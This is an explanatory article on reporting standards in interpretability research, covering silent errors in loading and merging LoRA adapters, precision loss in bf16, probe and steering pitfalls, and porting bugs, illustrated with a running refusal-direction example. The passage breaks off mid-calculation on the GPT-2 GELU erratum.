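# Reporting standards in interpretability research: hidden errors, preregistration and candid limitations

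## What interpretability papers measure and how an error stays hidden

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its weights and internal activations. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and activations are the numbers or vectors it computes from them as it processes an input. Developers design a training procedure that finds a language model's billions of weights, rather than writing them by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do.

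Much of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach a practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They describe two ways to reach that understanding. Researchers can take the network apart, propose a function for each part and test the proposal, or they can start from a human concept, such as honesty or refusal, and look for what corresponds to it inside the network.

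Reporting standards are rules about what a paper must check and disclose before readers can rely on its explanation. Interpretability research needs them because its claims rest on many software steps, and a mistake in almost any step can leave the final numbers looking normal.

### From a weights file to a sentence in an abstract

Suppose a research group fine-tunes an open chat model on medical conversations and wants to know whether this damaged whatever inside the model makes it refuse harmful requests. The group hopes to write that "the refusal direction survives medical fine-tuning".

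Retraining every weight takes a lot of compute, so the group trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of matrices whose product is added to the model's frozen weights. The group can keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it at run time, or merge it by permanently adding its update to the base weights and saving the result as one ordinary checkpoint.

A program then loads the files, matching each named block of numbers to a slot in the network and converting the numbers to some precision, often 16 bits each and sometimes 4. All the group's later work uses this loaded model in memory, even if it differs from the files on disk.

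A tokeniser then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a template adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Many models also expect a special token at the beginning. Each layer of the model computes a vector for each token. The group runs the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. For each request, the group saves the vector from the same middle layer at the last token before the reply.

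The group trains a probe on these saved activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from them. If the probe sorts 95% of unseen requests correctly, the difference between harmful and harmless requests can be read at that layer. Probing is old by the field's standards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested layer after layer for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

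A probe only reads activations, so the group uses steering to test whether the information affects behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the activations during a run. In the method Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher feeds the model pairs of contrasting inputs, records the activation at one layer for each input, and averages the differences to get a steering vector $v$. While the model generates its reply, the software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If refusals rise when $\alpha$ is positive and fall when it is negative, the direction has some influence on refusing.

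The group could also derive the concepts from the data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, and that researchers treat the entries as candidate concepts. If an entry becomes active mainly before refusals, the group can steer with it.

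The last two steps are to compute a metric (here, the probe's accuracy and the share of replies that a script counts as refusals) and to write the sentence in the abstract.

### Three ways to be wrong without noticing

A silent error is a mistake that raises no exception and gives plausible output, so only a deliberate check reveals it. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of LoRA adapters trained on single documents, devotes a section to four silent errors of its own, each of which had produced "a clean result we were prepared to report".

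Some of these mistakes lead a researcher to measure the wrong object. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language vision model for cybersecurity, reports one example. The program renamed the network's weight blocks before loading a saved checkpoint, so the names no longer matched, and the loader, in its permissive setting, skipped whatever it could not match. As a result, all 22 attention layers ran on randomly initialized weights. The team confirmed this by measuring the norm of the weights, which was 40.9668, against a theoretical value of 40.96 for random initialization.

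Adapters are another source of error. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew random samples of 40 public adapters for each of several base models from the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model from the one specified, and a further 18% had weights close to zero. Many of the mismatched adapters work well on their proper base, so the 66% figure indicates how often a careless user would pair an adapter with the wrong base, but it is a poor guide to how many adapters are broken.

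Merging an adapter into its base model can change the model's behavior, even when both are the right ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 checkpoints. To pass a test fixed beforehand, the two versions had to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and differ by no more than two percentage points on three headline rates. Only 3 checkpoints passed. Most differences in the rates were small, but merging weakened the effect of one training method, which is consistent with rounding having erased its small update.

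In *Mostly Reading*, a merging routine shrank each adapter's contribution too much, and the shrinkage grew with the number of adapters, so the team was measuring the wrong object. Performance fell smoothly, from 0.82 of the specialist adapters' score at four documents to 0.62 at 32, and the team attributed this to the merging method itself. The scaling error accounted for the whole decline.

These papers are mostly about training and merging, but an interpretability study has to load its model by the same steps. If the medical adapter in the running example never loads, the group examines the unmodified base model, finds the refusal direction intact, and reports the result it hoped for.

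A team can also choose the right object and measure it incorrectly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of fine-tuning methods for prompt-safety classification, lists among its errata a reference score that the team had measured with a doubled start-of-sequence token. The later score, measured without the extra token, differed from the earlier one by more than the half percentage point that the plan allowed. *Mostly Reading* reports that a repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words, was left on in some of its evaluations but not in others. The team mistook the resulting scatter for randomness in the compressed model. The inconsistent setting also raised one merging method's best result to 1.006 times the specialists' score, whereas the figure under consistent settings is 0.994.

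The remaining failure is to claim more than a sound measurement supports. Our group's probe may really reach 95% on the right model and tokens, but that would show only that the harmful-harmless distinction can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it when it refuses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a mismatch between the claim and the estimand, the quantity that the procedure actually estimates. The mismatch can also be one of scope. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat-formatted data, and that failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text. The chat data could not support calling it "the model's refusal feature".

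A careful reader can often catch over-reading from the paper alone by comparing the claim with the measurement. A skipped weight block or a doubled token usually doesn't show in the text, so someone has to open the files or run the code to find it.

### Why wrong results look right

Bugs of this sort occur throughout machine learning, but in other areas researchers can often check their results against known answers. If a model that should pass a mathematics test scores at chance, somebody looks for the fault. Interpretability researchers have no independent record of which layer of a chat model carries information about refusal, so they can compare their finding only with their own expectation. They are least likely to look for bugs when the two agree.

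A broken model can also give results that look sound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper does a similar test on BERT, an older language model. It trains a probe on each layer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, then repeats this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

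A probe can score well on random layers because much of the information it needs is already in the vectors that stand for individual words and survives a pass through those layers, as the paper points out for a companion test on parts of speech. A refusal probe has the same weakness, since requests for explosives and requests for bread recipes contain different words. If half of our group's layers had loaded as noise, the probe might well still have reached a publishable accuracy. The problem isn't limited to probes, since the same paper cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

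An error can also produce a null result. Suppose the group steers the medical model and refusals do not change. The fine-tuning may have disconnected the direction from behaviour, but the result would look the same if the code attached the steering vector to a layer that the program never calls, if $\alpha$ was zero, or if the vector was too small to matter. A similar error affected the training of *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, where 21% of the trainable weight blocks had not changed at all after 300 steps because each update was smaller than the smallest increment the number format could hold. Anyone who evaluated that model and saw no improvement could have concluded that the training method does not work. The team treated the defect as a possible explanation for its weak results until it had fixed the problem.

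### Do causal interventions already solve this?

Many researchers would answer that probes are known to be weak, and that this is why the field moved to interventions. The standard one is activation patching. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set it out as follows. Run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copy the activation of a component $k$ from the clean run into the corrupted run, and see how much of the original behaviour returns:

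$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, and $F$ measures the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model favours the first word of a refusal. A large $\Delta_F(k)$ counts as evidence that component $k$ contributes to the behaviour.

Interventions are a partial safeguard against hidden errors. They work well against the most common over-reading of a probe, which is to assume that the model uses any information the probe can read. If the model doesn't use the information, pushing activations along its direction should leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged. A clear positive effect also proves that the intervention code ran. A steering vector built from scrambled labels would be unlikely to raise refusals with one sign and lower them with the other.

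A successful intervention doesn't show that the intended model was tested, because steering can also work well on the base model when an adapter has failed to load. A faulty prompt format can affect both the clean and patched runs, so the difference between them may look normal. Similarly, a script that miscounts refusals will do so with and without the steering vector. Intervening also doesn't make a flat result any less ambiguous.

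The results of interventions also depend on the researcher's choices. Lan and colleagues note that a corrupted prompt can push activations outside the model's normal range, which creates spurious effects. They also note that scoring with probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) can change which components rank as important. Lee and colleagues add that intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

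*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates a subtler difficulty, redundancy, with a toy network. The network copies an input $X$ of 0 or 1 into two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct when $B$ is switched off, so the explanation "the network works through $A$" passes that test perfectly. "The network works through $B$" passes the matching test, in which $A$ is switched off. Forcing $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the $B$-only account, which predicts 0 where the real network outputs 1. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the $A$-only account in the same way, so only the account that includes both nodes survives both interventions. We know which interventions to try in the toy network, but in a large model the redundant pathways may depend on context, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

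This has already happened with peer-reviewed work. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic) and reached contradictory accounts of the algorithm. A third paper later brought both accounts under a broader framework. Lan and colleagues describe the two papers as partially correct and say their methods make them incomparable. Small networks trained on a mathematically defined task are about as favourable a setting as the field has.

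So interventions reduce the risk of reading too much into a result if they are varied enough, but they do little about a wrong model or a wrong measurement.

### What surveys say about reproducibility

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that reproducibility in the field is "often underreported". They blame heavy training procedures, many free settings, and results that vary with seemingly irrelevant factors. They also criticize hand-picked examples and missing baselines. These are expert judgements, not based on a count of how often the problems occur.

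In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support. The 90% figure is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate of published papers, because the sample was small, AI research agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and an item failed if any one of three runs flagged it.

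One agent-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its proposed circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour. The rerun gave 0.72. The results differed because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Among the human-written projects, one repository lacked the code for probing and robustness experiments that its paper reports, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

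Bai and colleagues also found that, with full access, the checking agent agreed more than 80% of the time with human experts who had rerun the projects themselves. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent lacked the code or permission to run it.

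## Confirming that a fine-tuned adapter was merged correctly

The refusal study in the running example means little unless the medical adapter is in the model the group examines. Merging adds a matrix to the weights of each part of the network that the adapter modifies, and the software saves the result without reporting an error even if the sum is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a merge

For each weight matrix $W$ that it modifies, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. Merging adds the scaled product of the two to the original weights, as *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), a study of how overtraining harms merged models, sets out:

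$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the strength of the update. The person who trains the adapter chooses $\alpha$, and the adapter's configuration file records it along with $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in $W$.

$B$ is zero when training starts, so an untrained adapter leaves the model unchanged. After training, the product $BA$ generally has a non-zero entry for every weight in $W$, however low the rank. A merge therefore changes millions of weights, most of them by very little.

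A program can also leave $W$ unchanged and compute $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ for each input $x$. In exact arithmetic this equals $W'x$, so papers often treat the merged and unmerged versions as one model. But computers round numbers, and the two versions round at different points.

### What each fault would look like in a paper

The simplest fault is that the adapter never reaches the weights. A script may load the adapter and then save the base model, or the names in the adapter file may not match those in the network, so that $B$ stays at zero. The group then compares the base model with itself. The supposedly merged model has exactly the same refusal rate and probe accuracy as the base, and their refusal directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 (the value for identical directions; perpendicular ones score 0). Even light fine-tuning moves activations a little, so the group should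 suspect a failed merge when the results match this exactly.

An adapter can also be applied to the weights and barely change them. *Audit Before You Merge* describes one such public adapter, listed as a code specialist for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team measured each adapter by the Frobenius norm of its update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The code adapter had a norm of 0.02, while the four adapters the team accepted ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. On ten short prompts, the model with the code adapter chose the same next token as the base model every time. When the team added it to a merge of the four accepted adapters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.3 percentage points, well within the standard error.

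A paper that included this adapter in a "four-adapter merge" would misdescribe its model, because only three adapters would really have been merged. An interpretability paper could also report that code fine-tuning leaves some internal feature intact when hardly any fine-tuning had taken place.

An adapter trained on a different version of the base model can sharply lower the merged model's accuracy. Another adapter in the same audit was publicly listed for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file gave Llama-3 as the base. Adding it to the four accepted adapters cut accuracy on GSM8K from 61.5% to 38.1% and on the programming test HumanEval from 47.6% to 40.9%. (The paper's text gives the GSM8K loss as 22.2 points, but the two scores differ by 23.4.) The team's original set of four had included both this adapter and the near-empty one. Merging that set lowered GSM8K accuracy by 21.7 points relative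 to the base model, compared with 9.2 for the accepted set, so more than half of the apparent forgetting came from the choice of adapters.

The Llama-3 adapter passes a check on size alone, because its norm is about 46. A quick look at the outputs doesn't catch the problem either, because the adapter left the model's next token unchanged on 80% of the short prompts, within the accepted adapters' range of 60% to 80%. Only the base model's name in the configuration file showed the mismatch. The team then found two more mismatches among four adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Their norms were ordinary, at 3.6 and 7.2, but their declared bases were v0.1 and v0.2.

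The ablation shows that the Llama-3 adapter caused the drop, but not that the version mismatch was the reason. The team never scored the adapter on Llama-3, and its update is nearly three times as large as the next largest, so it may damage any base model. In either case, the danger for the refusal study is that the group would see the refusal direction badly disturbed and blame the medical data.

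An adapter's update can also have the wrong scale. If someone loads an adapter onto a checkpoint that already contains it, the weights become $W + 2\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The measured effect would then be stronger than the real one but in the expected direction, so the group would have little reason to doubt it.

The opposite mistake is easy to make with a variant of LoRA that divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which adapts an image generator to visual tasks such as depth estimation, used this variant with a rank of 64 and a resulting scale of 8. A program that ignored the setting and divided by $r$ would apply a scale of 1, an eighth of the scale used in training, and the fine-tuning would look ineffective. The faulty merging routine in *Mostly Reading* also shrank its adapters' contributions, and the team mistook the result for a property of the method.

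Combining several adapters adds another trap. Summing the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately gives

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* advises against this for that reason, more or less: the two adapters' internal representations need not match. *Open Vision Banana* avoided the cross terms by stacking the matrices side by side, so that each $B$ meets only its own $A$.

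Failing to merge some of the adapted modules is probably the most misleading fault for interpretability. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* compares four ways of training a model to ignore unsupported hints in a prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". Three of them put adapters only on the attention matrices. The fourth, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), also adapts the feed-forward layers and the final matrix that turns vectors into token scores. A merging script that handled only attention would drop much of an RMCT adapter. The trained behaviour would weaken, and a layer-by-layer analysis would show training acting entirely through attention, which would look like a discovery about mechanism.

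The team nearly made a related mistake in an analysis that copied attention weights from the trained models into the original model. Eleven minutes after registering its prediction, the team added an erratum excluding RMCT, because copying attention weights could not transfer the rest of the adapter.

### How rounding erases an update

The remaining fault is rounding, which can occur even when the code has no bugs. Many open models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where neighbouring bf16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. When a program saves a merged weight, it rounds it to the nearest bf16 value, so an update smaller than half the gap, about 0.00006, disappears.

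The bf16 value closest to 0.02 is 0.02002, and the next one up is 0.02014. If a weight is 0.02002 and the adapter adds 0.00004, the sum rounds back to 0.02002 and the merge leaves the weight unchanged. If the adapter adds 0.00007, the sum rounds up to 0.02014, so the weight moves by 0.00012, nearly twice the change learned in training.

The fp16 format also uses 16 bits. It keeps 11 significant bits but has a much narrower range. Its values near 0.02 are about 0.000015 apart, one-eighth of the spacing in bf16. The update of 0.00004 would round to roughly 0.000046, and only updates below about 0.000008 would round to zero.

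The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight. According to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026), an update has to reach about 0.2–0.4% of the weight's magnitude to survive rounding. An update of 0.00004 would be lost on a weight of 0.02 but would survive on a weight of 0.002. Whether an update survives therefore depends on the size of the base weight, regardless of how much the update matters for behaviour.

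This is why a small, spread-out update loses the most. For example, an update with a norm of 0.04 might apply to a million weights near 0.02. If it is spread evenly, it changes each weight by 0.00004, and rounding erases all of it. If it is concentrated on 10,000 weights, it changes each of them by 0.0004, and nearly all of it survives rounding. The spread-out update may still have had an effect before the merge, because the program summed its million contributions before rounding the output. LoRA updates tend to be spread out, since $BA$ changes every weight.

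Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI measured how much of the adapter's update was lost in merging for their own release, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights had changes large enough to survive rounding. Merging into bf16 removed 66% of the update's norm. Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's lower-precision release of the model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, removed 93%, and the modules stored in 4 bits did not change. The share of the norm that survived a bf16 merge rose from 7% at step 5 of training to 34% at step 100.

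Sandha and colleagues found that rounding changes the direction of the update as well as its size. The change that survived rounding had a cosine similarity of only 0.24–0.28 with the update that training had produced. At 0.26, about 7% of the surviving change's squared norm lies along the trained update. Anyone who subtracts the base weights from such a merged checkpoint to study what fine-tuning changed is mostly looking at the pattern of rounding.

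Their remedy was to round the weights during training as well, so that the optimiser works on the part of the update that survives. An ordinary adapter they trained for comparison, with the same data and objective, kept almost the same share of its update after merging but lost most of its benchmark gain. This is a company's account of its own method, on one very large model with deliberately small updates, so the rounding arithmetic will carry over to other adapters but the percentages won't carry over to all of them.

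### What 51 merged checkpoints showed

The consistency-training study compares merged and unmerged adapters the most carefully of these works. Its early measurement tools merged each adapter into bf16 weights, although training used the adapters unmerged. The team noticed this mismatch during an audit before writing the paper.

The team then set the pass rule described earlier, before looking at any results. The rule's three headline rates were how often a model followed the type of hint used in training, how often it followed five other types, and how accurate it was without hints. By later that day, all seven checkpoints compared so far had failed, and the team decided to redo every adapter result with the adapter unmerged.

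Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1% across the 51 checkpoints, and only 3 passed. At 97.5%, a typical value, about 85 of the 3,406 test answers change. For most training methods, the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the headline rates hardly moved. The exception was RMCT, whose rates rose on both models. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the smaller model, merging raised the rate of following the trained hint by 3.3 percentage points and the rate for other hints by 5.9 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the increases were 1.3 and 2.5 points. In each case the merged model had moved back towards the original one, so a paper based on merged weights would have understated how well RMCT works.

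*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following* offers a rounding explanation that fits the arithmetic well. The explanation is likely but not established, because the paper does not report how much of each RMCT update survived.

The effect on the study's conclusions was modest. The analysis that copied attention weights gave the same verdicts on merged Llama models as on unmerged ones, but when the team reselected its learning rates on unmerged adapters, two of the ten changed. For one of those two methods, activation consistency training, the average depth at which training had edited the attention weights moved from layer 10.0 to layer 16.9, out of 26. A paper on where fine-tuning acts could easily have used that number as its main result. Merging may not be the only cause of the shift, because the team also changed how it read the models' answers, and the scores at the two learning rates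 were almost equal (0.559 and 0.563).

Merging can also nearly eliminate one internal measurement while barely changing others. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted secret strings in a vision-language model, then trained a second adapter on data without the strings to see whether the model's memory of them changed. After training on refusals, the model's error on the ordinary words before the secret rose by 0.0297 with the second adapter unmerged, but by only 0.0014 after merging, which is 95% less. In two of the other experiments, the change measured on the secret itself kept 98% of its size after merging. The researchers claim no cause for the difference. For the refusal study, identical refusal rates before and after merging would therefore not guarantee identical probe results.

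A search of preprints found no first-hand account of a failed merge overturning an interpretability result. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the search did not cover blogs and forums, where researchers often describe such mistakes, and few papers report the comparison that would reveal one.

### Telling an error from precision loss

When merged and unmerged models give different outputs, you have to check the weights to find out whether someone made a mistake. Anyone who has $W$, $A$, $B$ and the scale can add the scaled $BA$ to $W$ in 32-bit precision, round the result to the format of the saved file, and compare it with the saved weights entry by entry. If everything matches, the merging code worked and the disagreement comes from rounding. Sandha and colleagues do this as the last step of their export. Differences of a single rounding step may only mean that the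 software rounded $BA$ before adding it. Larger differences, or differences confined to certain modules, point to an error.

A single number for each module identifies most faults. Write $s$ for the scale that training used, merge in 32-bit precision to get $W'_{32}$, and compute

$$c = \frac{\langle W'_{32} - W,\; sBA \rangle}{\lVert sBA \rVert_F^2}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This gives the share of the trained update that the merge actually added.

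| What happened | Value of $c$ |
|---|---|
| Correct merge | 1 in every module |
| Adapter never applied | 0 in every module |
| Adapter applied twice | 2 in every module |
| Scale divided by $r$ instead of $\sqrt{r}$, at rank 64 | 0.125 in every module |
| Some modules missed | 0 in those modules, 1 in the others |
| Adapter nearly zero | 1, with a tiny norm |
| Adapter trained on another base version | 1 in every module |

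The last row matters because choosing that adapter for that base was a mistake even though the merge was correct.

The calculation has to use 32-bit weights. In the bf16 release that Sandha and colleagues measured, 34% of the norm survived at a cosine similarity of about 0.26, and multiplying the two gives a $c$ of roughly 0.09. A researcher who computed $c$ from the rounded file could easily mistake this value for the wrong-scale fault in the table. $s$ should also come from the training code or the configuration file. If it is taken from the merging function, a wrong scale will appear on both sides and $c$ will equal 1 despite the error.

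Precision loss can substantially change a model's output even when the merge contains no error. *Sol-H3* (2026), a project to speed up a video generator, found that merging an adapter into bf16 weights changed the scene in one example and put grid-like patterns around the butterflies in it. No one reported a bug in the merged version. A faster method that kept the adapter separate reproduced the original output byte for byte on three test clips. The generator works in eight steps, each building on the one before, so small numerical differences can grow.

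Whether such a difference invalidates a result depends on which model the result is about. The consistency-training study makes claims about training methods, so it was right to test the unmerged adapters. *Open Vision Banana* released a merged bf16 model and scored that version because its users will run it. For the refusal study, the group should test the unmerged adapter if the claim is that medical fine-tuning preserves the refusal direction, since that is about training, but should examine the particular model file, including its rounding, if the claim is that this medical model still has a refusal direction.

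Leaving the adapter unmerged is safer when a research group has the choice. Groups usually merge for speed, but the saving can be small. In *Sol-H3*, generating a clip took about 26.3 seconds with a separate adapter and 24.8 seconds with merged weights, a difference of 6%. Some analysis tools accept only an ordinary checkpoint, so a group using them has to merge. It could save the merged weights in 32-bit precision if memory allows.

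### A procedure for checking a merge

The order below puts the cheap checks first. Each step can catch something that the earlier ones miss.

1. Identify the base model by its contents. Read the base name in the adapter's configuration file, not on its download page, and then compute a SHA-256 hash of the base model's weight files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file does. A name can mislead, since an exact copy of the right model may have a different name and an altered model may keep the old one. *Audit Before You Merge* publishes the start of the hash for each of its six candidate Llama adapters, and for each base model a hash of the configuration file and the first three weight files. Hashing all the weight files would be better. For a public adapter there may be no original hash to compare with, and the name is then the best evidence available. A group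 that trains its own adapter can record the hash at the time.

2. Compare the weights module by module. List every module that the adapter file contains, confirm that the merge changed each of them and nothing else, and compute $c$ for each. Then round to the final format, compare the saved file with the expected values, and note what share of the update's norm survived. *Open Vision Banana* checked its merges on three layers and found a largest difference of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. This is good evidence that the formula was right. Checking every module costs little more and would also catch one that the merge had skipped.

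3. Run the merged and unmerged versions on the same prompts. Use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so that random sampling doesn't add differences. Set the tolerance beforehand. The rule from the consistency-training study (99% agreement and headline rates within 0.02) is a reasonable starting point, though nothing makes those numbers right for every task. Perfect agreement is too much to ask. That study's log records an answer that differed between runs because two options had exactly equal scores in bf16. Running the unmerged version twice, with different batch sizes, will show how much disagreement to expect from numerical noise alone. The comparison should include the measurements that the paper relies on, so the refusal group would recompute its probe accuracy and steering effect as well as the refusal rate.

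4. Test for a behaviour that only the fine-tuned model shows. If an adapter silently failed to load, the merged and unmerged versions are both the base model, and step 3 will find that they agree perfectly. The refusal group could set aside medical questions on which the adapter clearly changed the answers during training, then score the base, the unmerged model and the merged model on them. If all three score alike, the group has no evidence that it is studying a fine-tuned model.

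A norm threshold can't replace this test. *Audit Before You Merge* rejects any adapter with a total norm below 1.0, which worked well for its candidates. That threshold would reject the adapter that Sandha and colleagues released, which has a norm of 0.12, yet they report that it raised their model's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 60.7 to 69.1.

Planted strings give an especially clear signal because the base model has practically no chance of producing them. Fan and colleagues trained their first adapter until the model recalled all 20 planted strings, and it still recalled all 20 after the merge. The measured shift from the second adapter, which had much weaker effects, fell by 95%. A strong behaviour can prove that one adapter is present while a subtle effect of another disappears, so this test is used in addition to step 3.

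5. Report which version produced each number. The methods section should give the base model and its hash, the adapter's hash, the rank, $\alpha$, the scaling rule, the list of modules, and the number format of the weights. If the group merged the adapter, it should add the share of the update that survived, the agreement with the unmerged version and the tolerance it had set. A failed check belongs in the paper too, with both sets of results. The consistency-training study does this method by method. It also names the one experiment it still ran on merged weights, an RMCT test in the original developers' own setup, and warns that RMCT's effect there may be understated.

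## Checking the configuration and the measuring code

The refusal group also depends on software to run the network, build the prompts, save the activations and count the refusals. A fault in that software makes the measurement wrong even if the right weights are on disk and the merge was clean.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) published an unusually frank list of such faults in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They studied language-model agents that ask needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when only one draft fits the request. They trained probes to predict these questions, steered the models away from them, and then fine-tuned the models to stop asking them.

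An appendix lists five bugs in the team's harness, the code that runs the models and records the results. Two stopped the program and so put no conclusion at risk. One of these left a model on the CPU, which caused an error at loading, and the other kept the unedited model in GPU memory until the largest model ran out of room. The remaining three bugs produced output that looked normal. The team says two of these would have led to a false conclusion, and nobody measured the effect of the third.

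### Running the network the weights belong to

A weights file doesn't contain the instructions for combining the weights, so a program has to supply them. Many interpretability groups use TransformerLens, an open-source library that exposes a model's activations at named points. Until version 3, its developers rewrote each architecture inside the library. In their migration guide, they call any divergence from the Hugging Face code "a latent source of bugs", and version 3 wraps that code instead.

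One of the three quiet bugs was in a port (a rewritten version) of OLMo-3-7B that left an attention weight unfilled. This made the activations at the last token before the reply bit-for-bit identical across different prompts. That token is the same formatting marker in every prompt, and a transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, so with attention broken, nothing from the user's question reached the marker.

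A refusal probe trained on those vectors would score at chance, and the group might report that medical fine-tuning had erased the refusal direction. Zavattari and colleagues caught the fault by checking that different prompts gave different activations at the last position. They had excluded OLMo-3 because of the broken port. Once they loaded it through the Hugging Face code, it became one of only five suitable model families out of the thirteen they considered.

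Most porting errors are less drastic. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the common ones, such as a wrong position encoding setting, a missing scale factor on Gemma's token embeddings, and a missing cap on the logits. A model with one of these errors may still write fluent text, so reading a few replies is a poor way to detect them.

A better test is to run the same tokens through the port and a reference implementation and compare the logits. The guide recommends 32-bit precision and the plainest attention code ("eager" attention) for both. The largest difference is then typically below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In bf16, rounding alone can produce differences of up to about 0.01.

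If the group can't tell whether a difference comes from rounding, it can repeat the comparison in 64-bit precision. Rounding differences shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same size. A layer-by-layer comparison then shows where the two programs' activations first differ.

### OpenAI's wrong GELU

An error in the activation function is even easier to miss than an unfilled weight. GPT-2 passes the input $x$ of each neuron through a function called GELU:

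$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GPT-2's code uses a very close approximation. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. The lowest possible output is about −0.17.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) presented OpenAI's attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activates each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description's score was usually the correlation between the predicted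 and true activations.

On 30 August 2023, nearly four months after publication, OpenAI added a notice to the project's README file, which Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has preserved. The team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original. The models' behaviour was very similar, but the neuron activations were off by the following amounts in GPT-2 small:

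| Percentile of activations | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.0090 |
| 90th | 0.0252 |
| 99th | 0.0839 |
| 99.9th | 0.1736 |

The notice doesn't identify the optimised function. One common fast substitute, $x$ multiplied by the logistic function of $1.702x$, never differs from GELU by more than about 0.02. If OpenAI used that one, the errors of 0.08 and 0.17 must have built up as each layer passed slightly wrong values to the next.

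What this means for the explanations depends on how strongly a neuron's activation varies. Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the activations and to GPT-4's predictions. If the true activations have standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, an explanation's score changes from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

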